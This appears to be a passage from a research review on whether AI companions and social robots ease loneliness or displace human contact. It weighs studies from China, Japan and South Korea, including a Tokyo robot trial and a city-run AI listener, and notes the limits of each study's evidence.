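In *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) found similar variety among 15 women and one man who used "With-you", an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social and dating app Soul. One woman used it to practise dating and become more confident in real life. Another turned to it instead of friends because it was "quicker and more convenient." A third said she might rather not date at all if she couldn't find someone like With-you. The first case resembles compensation and the other two displacement, although the third woman described a feeling and not necessarily what she went on to do.

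The AI boyfriend had faults that made it less appealing as a replacement for people. It called one user "baby" from the start, which she found forced, and later called her by a stranger's name. When another user confided in it, it suggested that she buy a virtual ice cream. Many of the users Lai and Cheon interviewed lowered their expectations or came to see it as a tool. Better software would fix some of these faults, which would also remove some of the reasons for preferring people. With only sixteen interviews, the study can show that both outcomes occur but not which is more common.

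### The withdrawals of July 2026

In late 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate people and interact with them emotionally. According to Lai and Cheon, the draft would require services to tell users that they were talking to an AI and remind them how long they had been using it. Larger providers would also need security assessments. The legal scholar Winston Ma described this as a move from "content safety" to "emotional safety".

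In July 2026, before new rules took effect, Doubao, Qwen and other services withdrew their custom companions. Press accounts described the grief of users who lost them. One user interviewed for an earlier study of attachment by Liu, Lo and colleagues had expected the end of the service to feel like a breakup.

The withdrawals would be an imperfect test of displacement, which predicts that some human contact returns when people stop using a chatbot. Users who lost a companion could move to another app, go back to the same chatbot without the custom character, or spend the evening alone, so only some of them would have given up AI company. But because the companies made the decision, the test would reduce the usual problem that people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot.

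Press accounts are not enough to tell whether users' contact with other people rose. Journalists are less likely to write about users who took the change calmly and phoned a friend, and a user who says she now sees more of her friends may misremember how often she saw them before. Researchers would need to have counted the meetings and calls of a broad group of users before July, counted them again some months later, and compared the change with that among people whose companions had stayed online. Chen and colleagues came close to making the first count. They finished their survey in May, and 141 of their 168 users were on Doubao, but they recorded how many people each user could turn to, not how much time they spent together.

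## What do studies in Japan find about lonely and isolated users?

In late 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office mailed its first opinion survey on loneliness and isolation to 3,000 adults, and 53.5% gave valid answers. Of these respondents, 48.4% said they felt familiar or rather familiar with loneliness and isolation, according to Jiji Press' *Nearly Half of Japanese Familiar with Loneliness, Isolation* (2025). Feeling familiar with loneliness is not quite the same as being lonely. In an earlier government survey, released in 2022, nearly one in three people reported feeling lonely in some form, according to a 2025 Japan Times feature on chatbots.

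It is less clear how many Japanese people confide in chatbots. Cotomo, a Japanese app for spoken small talk, had 1 million installs by the end of 2024, but that figure has the same weakness as XiaoIce's subscriber count. When the recruitment company Mynavi asked people what kind of person they would compare AI to, the most common answer among working adults was "counselor", at 21.6%, according to the news story *Experts warn over growing dependence on conversational AI*. This suggests that many people see AI as something to confide in, but it doesn't show how many do.

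### Companion apps and well-being

Atsushi Nakagomi and colleagues at Chiba University analysed a nationwide internet survey of about 14,000 adults. The university summarised their analysis in *対話型「AIコンパニオン」の利用が主観的ウェルビーイングを高める可能性* (2026) ("Using conversational 'AI companions' may raise subjective well-being"). Fewer than 300 respondents, or about 2%, used a companion app such as Replika, Character.AI or Cotomo. More than 11,000 used no AI at all. The rest used AI mainly for tasks such as searching and summarising.

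Participants rated their life satisfaction, happiness, purpose in life and meaning in life from 0 to 10. Companion users scored roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than non-users on the first three. The evidence is strongest for purpose, where the lower bound of the 95% interval is 0.17 points. The lower bounds for happiness and life satisfaction are 0.01 and 0.003, so those two differences could be close to zero. People who used AI only for tasks did not differ significantly from non-users, which makes it less likely that companion users scored higher just because they tend to try new technology.

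The gap between companion users and non-users was larger among lonelier people on all four ratings. The gap was largest among people who had moderate contact with friends, and smaller among those who had very little or a great deal. Family ties made no clear difference to the gap.

Loneliness and social isolation gave different results here. If companion apps mainly made up for missing contact, the people with the fewest friends should have shown the largest gap, much as Chen and colleagues found among older people in Guangzhou. Nakagomi's team suggests that people in the middle have some friends but not enough, and that a companion app adds to the contact they have. People with almost no friends may also have problems, such as illness or unemployment, that chatting does little to relieve.

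The conflict with the Guangzhou findings may be smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues combined family and friends in one score and fitted a straight line to the gap, which cannot show a peak in the middle. The Japanese peak is also uncertain. Dividing fewer than 300 users into three equal groups by friendship would leave fewer than 100 in each, and Chiba University warns that such small numbers make the estimates of who benefits most imprecise.

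The survey was cross-sectional, so it cannot show that the apps raised anyone's well-being. The researchers also identified companion users by the apps they used, so someone who confided in ChatGPT every night could have counted as a task user.

### Six months of ChatGPT use

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) covers some people the Chiba survey could have missed. The researchers followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and distinguished seven uses of ChatGPT: conversation, asking questions, seeking advice, writing sentences, programming, organising data and translation. They tested whether loneliness could explain any link between each use and well-being.

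At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT in more social ways, such as asking it questions or seeking its advice, tended to be lonelier, and these uses were indirectly linked to lower well-being through loneliness. The researchers found no such indirect link over the six months.

A shy woman might ask ChatGPT for advice every evening from January to June, while her sociable brother asks once a month. If she is lonelier than he is throughout, and neither becomes lonelier, a survey in either month would still link advice-seeking to loneliness. If ChatGPT were causing the loneliness, people who came to rely on it more should have grown lonelier than people whose habits stayed the same. The researchers used a model to test for this pattern.

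The result counts against the idea that asking ChatGPT for advice steadily makes people lonelier and less happy. It fits better with lonely people turning to ChatGPT, or with a third cause, such as moving to a new city, that leaves people both lonely and in need of advice. But it doesn't rule out harm, because few participants may have changed their habits much in six months, or the harm may have happened before the study began. The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-term. That is possible, but a lasting difference between lonely and sociable people would explain the same pattern even if ChatGPT had no effect.

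Over time, programming with ChatGPT was significantly associated with a decline in well-being, and loneliness did not explain the association. This one significant result may be due to chance. With seven uses tested at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, if the tests are independent and not corrected for multiple comparisons.

The study is also weaker evidence about companionship than its size suggests. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, and the researchers counted asking questions as a social use, although many questions are presumably about things like recipes or train times. The link with loneliness was most notable for questions and advice, not for conversation, which is the use most like talking to a companion chatbot.

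### A robot for people living alone

A randomised trial is better at showing cause and effect. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, report one from in and around Tokyo that tested a robot rather than an app. They recruited people aged 65 or over who lived alone and scored as lonely on a short questionnaire. They randomly assigned 36 people to receive a robot for four weeks and 37 to receive nothing during the trial but have the chance to try the robot afterwards. Sixty-eight finished, 34 in each group. Their average age was 82, and all but four were women.

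When a participant spoke to the humanoid robot, BOCCO emo, it sent a recording to a human operator, who wrote a reply for it to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts so somebody could answer at any hour. The robot also delivered morning and evening activities, such as quizzes, and reminded people to take their medicine. Relatives could type messages on a smartphone for it to speak. Participants exchanged messages with it 5.5 times a day on average.

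| Outcome | Robot group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Difference between the changes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20 to 80) | 41.2 → 37.4 | 39.3 → 38.9 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Well-being (0 to 25) | 14.5 → 16.6 | 14.6 → 14.9 | +1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Contacts with other people per month | 36.6 → 36.8 | 37.3 → 37.4 | +0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group than in the control group, a modest effect. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around the 7-point difference found in an earlier trial of a robot seal, and the confidence interval for their own result comes close to zero. Depression, laughter and trust in other people did not change significantly.

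Participants knew whether they had a robot, and those who enjoyed it may have rated their loneliness more favourably. The control group received nothing, so any benefit could have come from four weeks of attention rather than from the robot itself. A daily phone call from a volunteer might have worked as well or better. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, call for studies that compare such technology with human support as well as with usual care.

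The last row of the table is the most important for the dispute over displacement. Murayama and Takase asked how often people met or phoned friends, neighbours and relatives, which few studies of companion technology do. The average hardly changed in either group. People felt less lonely without seeing or calling others noticeably less, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. However, the trial lasted only four weeks, and the interval includes both a loss and a gain of nearly eight contacts a month, about a fifth of the average.

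The row also shows that most of these people were not isolated. They lived alone and felt lonely, but they averaged more than one contact a day. A trial with people who speak to somebody only once a week could have different results.

In written comments at the end, some participants said the robot had enriched their contact with others. An 84-year-old woman had introduced it to her friends, and it became something to talk about. Another woman, aged 89, was happy to talk with her daughter and grandchildren through it. Murayama and Takase conclude from such comments that the robot led to more frequent social interaction, but only 5 of the 42 remarks they classified were of this type, and the contact figures don't show an increase. The figures may have missed some contact, because the questions covered meetings, phone calls, emails and faxes, and people may not have counted family messages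 that arrived through the robot. Contact may also have become more enjoyable without becoming more frequent.

### Can a robot stand for a chatbot on a phone?

The trial is better evidence about a remote befriending service than about AI, mainly because people wrote BOCCO emo's replies. Participants were in effect corresponding with a team of strangers trained to be kind to them. Murayama and Takase think the results should apply to automated robots, because users of such robots describe similar experiences. But similar comments don't show that the effect would be equally large, and Murayama and Takase also report that human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic.

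The robot also started conversations, whereas many chatbots wait until somebody opens an app. A small Japanese pilot suggests that this difference could matter, because many people who signed up rarely or never used the chatbot. In *Chat GPT を用いた AI 心理士によって well-being を高める社会を創造できるか？* ("Can an AI psychologist using ChatGPT create a society with greater well-being?"), 伊角 (Isumi) offered mostly full-time workers an AI counsellor on LINE, where Rinna had also appeared. Of the 45 people who signed up, 23 used it. Among the 18 users who answered the final questionnaire, half had opened it on only one of the six days, and more than 80% had three or fewer exchanges a day.

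Most of the 18 said the counsellor had made them feel better, but their loneliness rose slightly, from 5.0 to 5.7 on a scale from 3 to 12, compared with a rise from 5.4 to 5.6 among five people who had not used it. The difference was not significant. Users also became somewhat more likely to say they would take their problems to a partner or relative, but that change was not significant either. The pilot had so few people and such light use that it could have missed either a real benefit or a real harm.

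In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 176 South Korean students used Luda Lee, a phone chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student, for four weeks. Their loneliness fell by about 1.6 points. The study had no control group, so the chatbot may not have caused the whole drop. In the Japanese robot trial, loneliness fell by 0.6 points even among people who had received nothing.

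The robot trial therefore makes it plausible that regular, friendly replies comfort lonely people who live alone. But we can't infer from it how much a phone chatbot would comfort them, especially someone who has to remember to open it.

### The worry about replacing people

Satake and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, showed a robot that ran on a large language model to 17 older people in London focus groups. In Osaka, they interviewed eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia) after they had the robot at home for a week. Participants thought such a robot could support lonely people but worried that it might replace human contact. Their more immediate complaints included slow replies and conversations that lacked depth.

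These are concerns about what might happen, not reports that anybody was already seeing less of their family. Satake and colleagues studied whether people would accept the robot, not whether it worked. They also fitted the Osaka interviews into themes drawn from the larger London group, so the study is weak evidence on whether the worry is equally strong in Japan.

In a small study at Tohoku University, by contrast, ten people aged 65 to 74 talked about the past with a version of Cotomo for half an hour twice a week over three months, while another ten did not. Kentaro Oba, who leads the study, told The Japan Times that the Cotomo users were more likely to maintain or increase their desire for human connection. The finding is preliminary, and the app's developer is a partner in the research. The finding also concerns how much people wanted company, not how much they had. A chatbot that left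 people wanting more company without helping them find any could make them lonelier.

From February to April 2025, the city of Hachioji in western Tokyo offered residents HachiKoko, an AI listener designed to avoid replacing human contact. It ended every conversation after at most 15 turns, compared with an average of 23 for XiaoIce, and then recommended a human consultation service. Fumihiko Tsujino of the city's welfare department said the limit was meant to stop users from becoming too dependent.

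Residents used HachiKoko 1,243 times, and about 19% of users came back for another session. Sessions lasted 63 minutes on average, which is more than four minutes per turn even for people who reached the turn limit. Users therefore either wrote at length or left the page open while they did something else. In surveys, 95.6% of respondents said they were satisfied. Tsujino did not report how many users then contacted one of the city's 13 consultation desks, which would better show whether the chatbot had led isolated people to human help.
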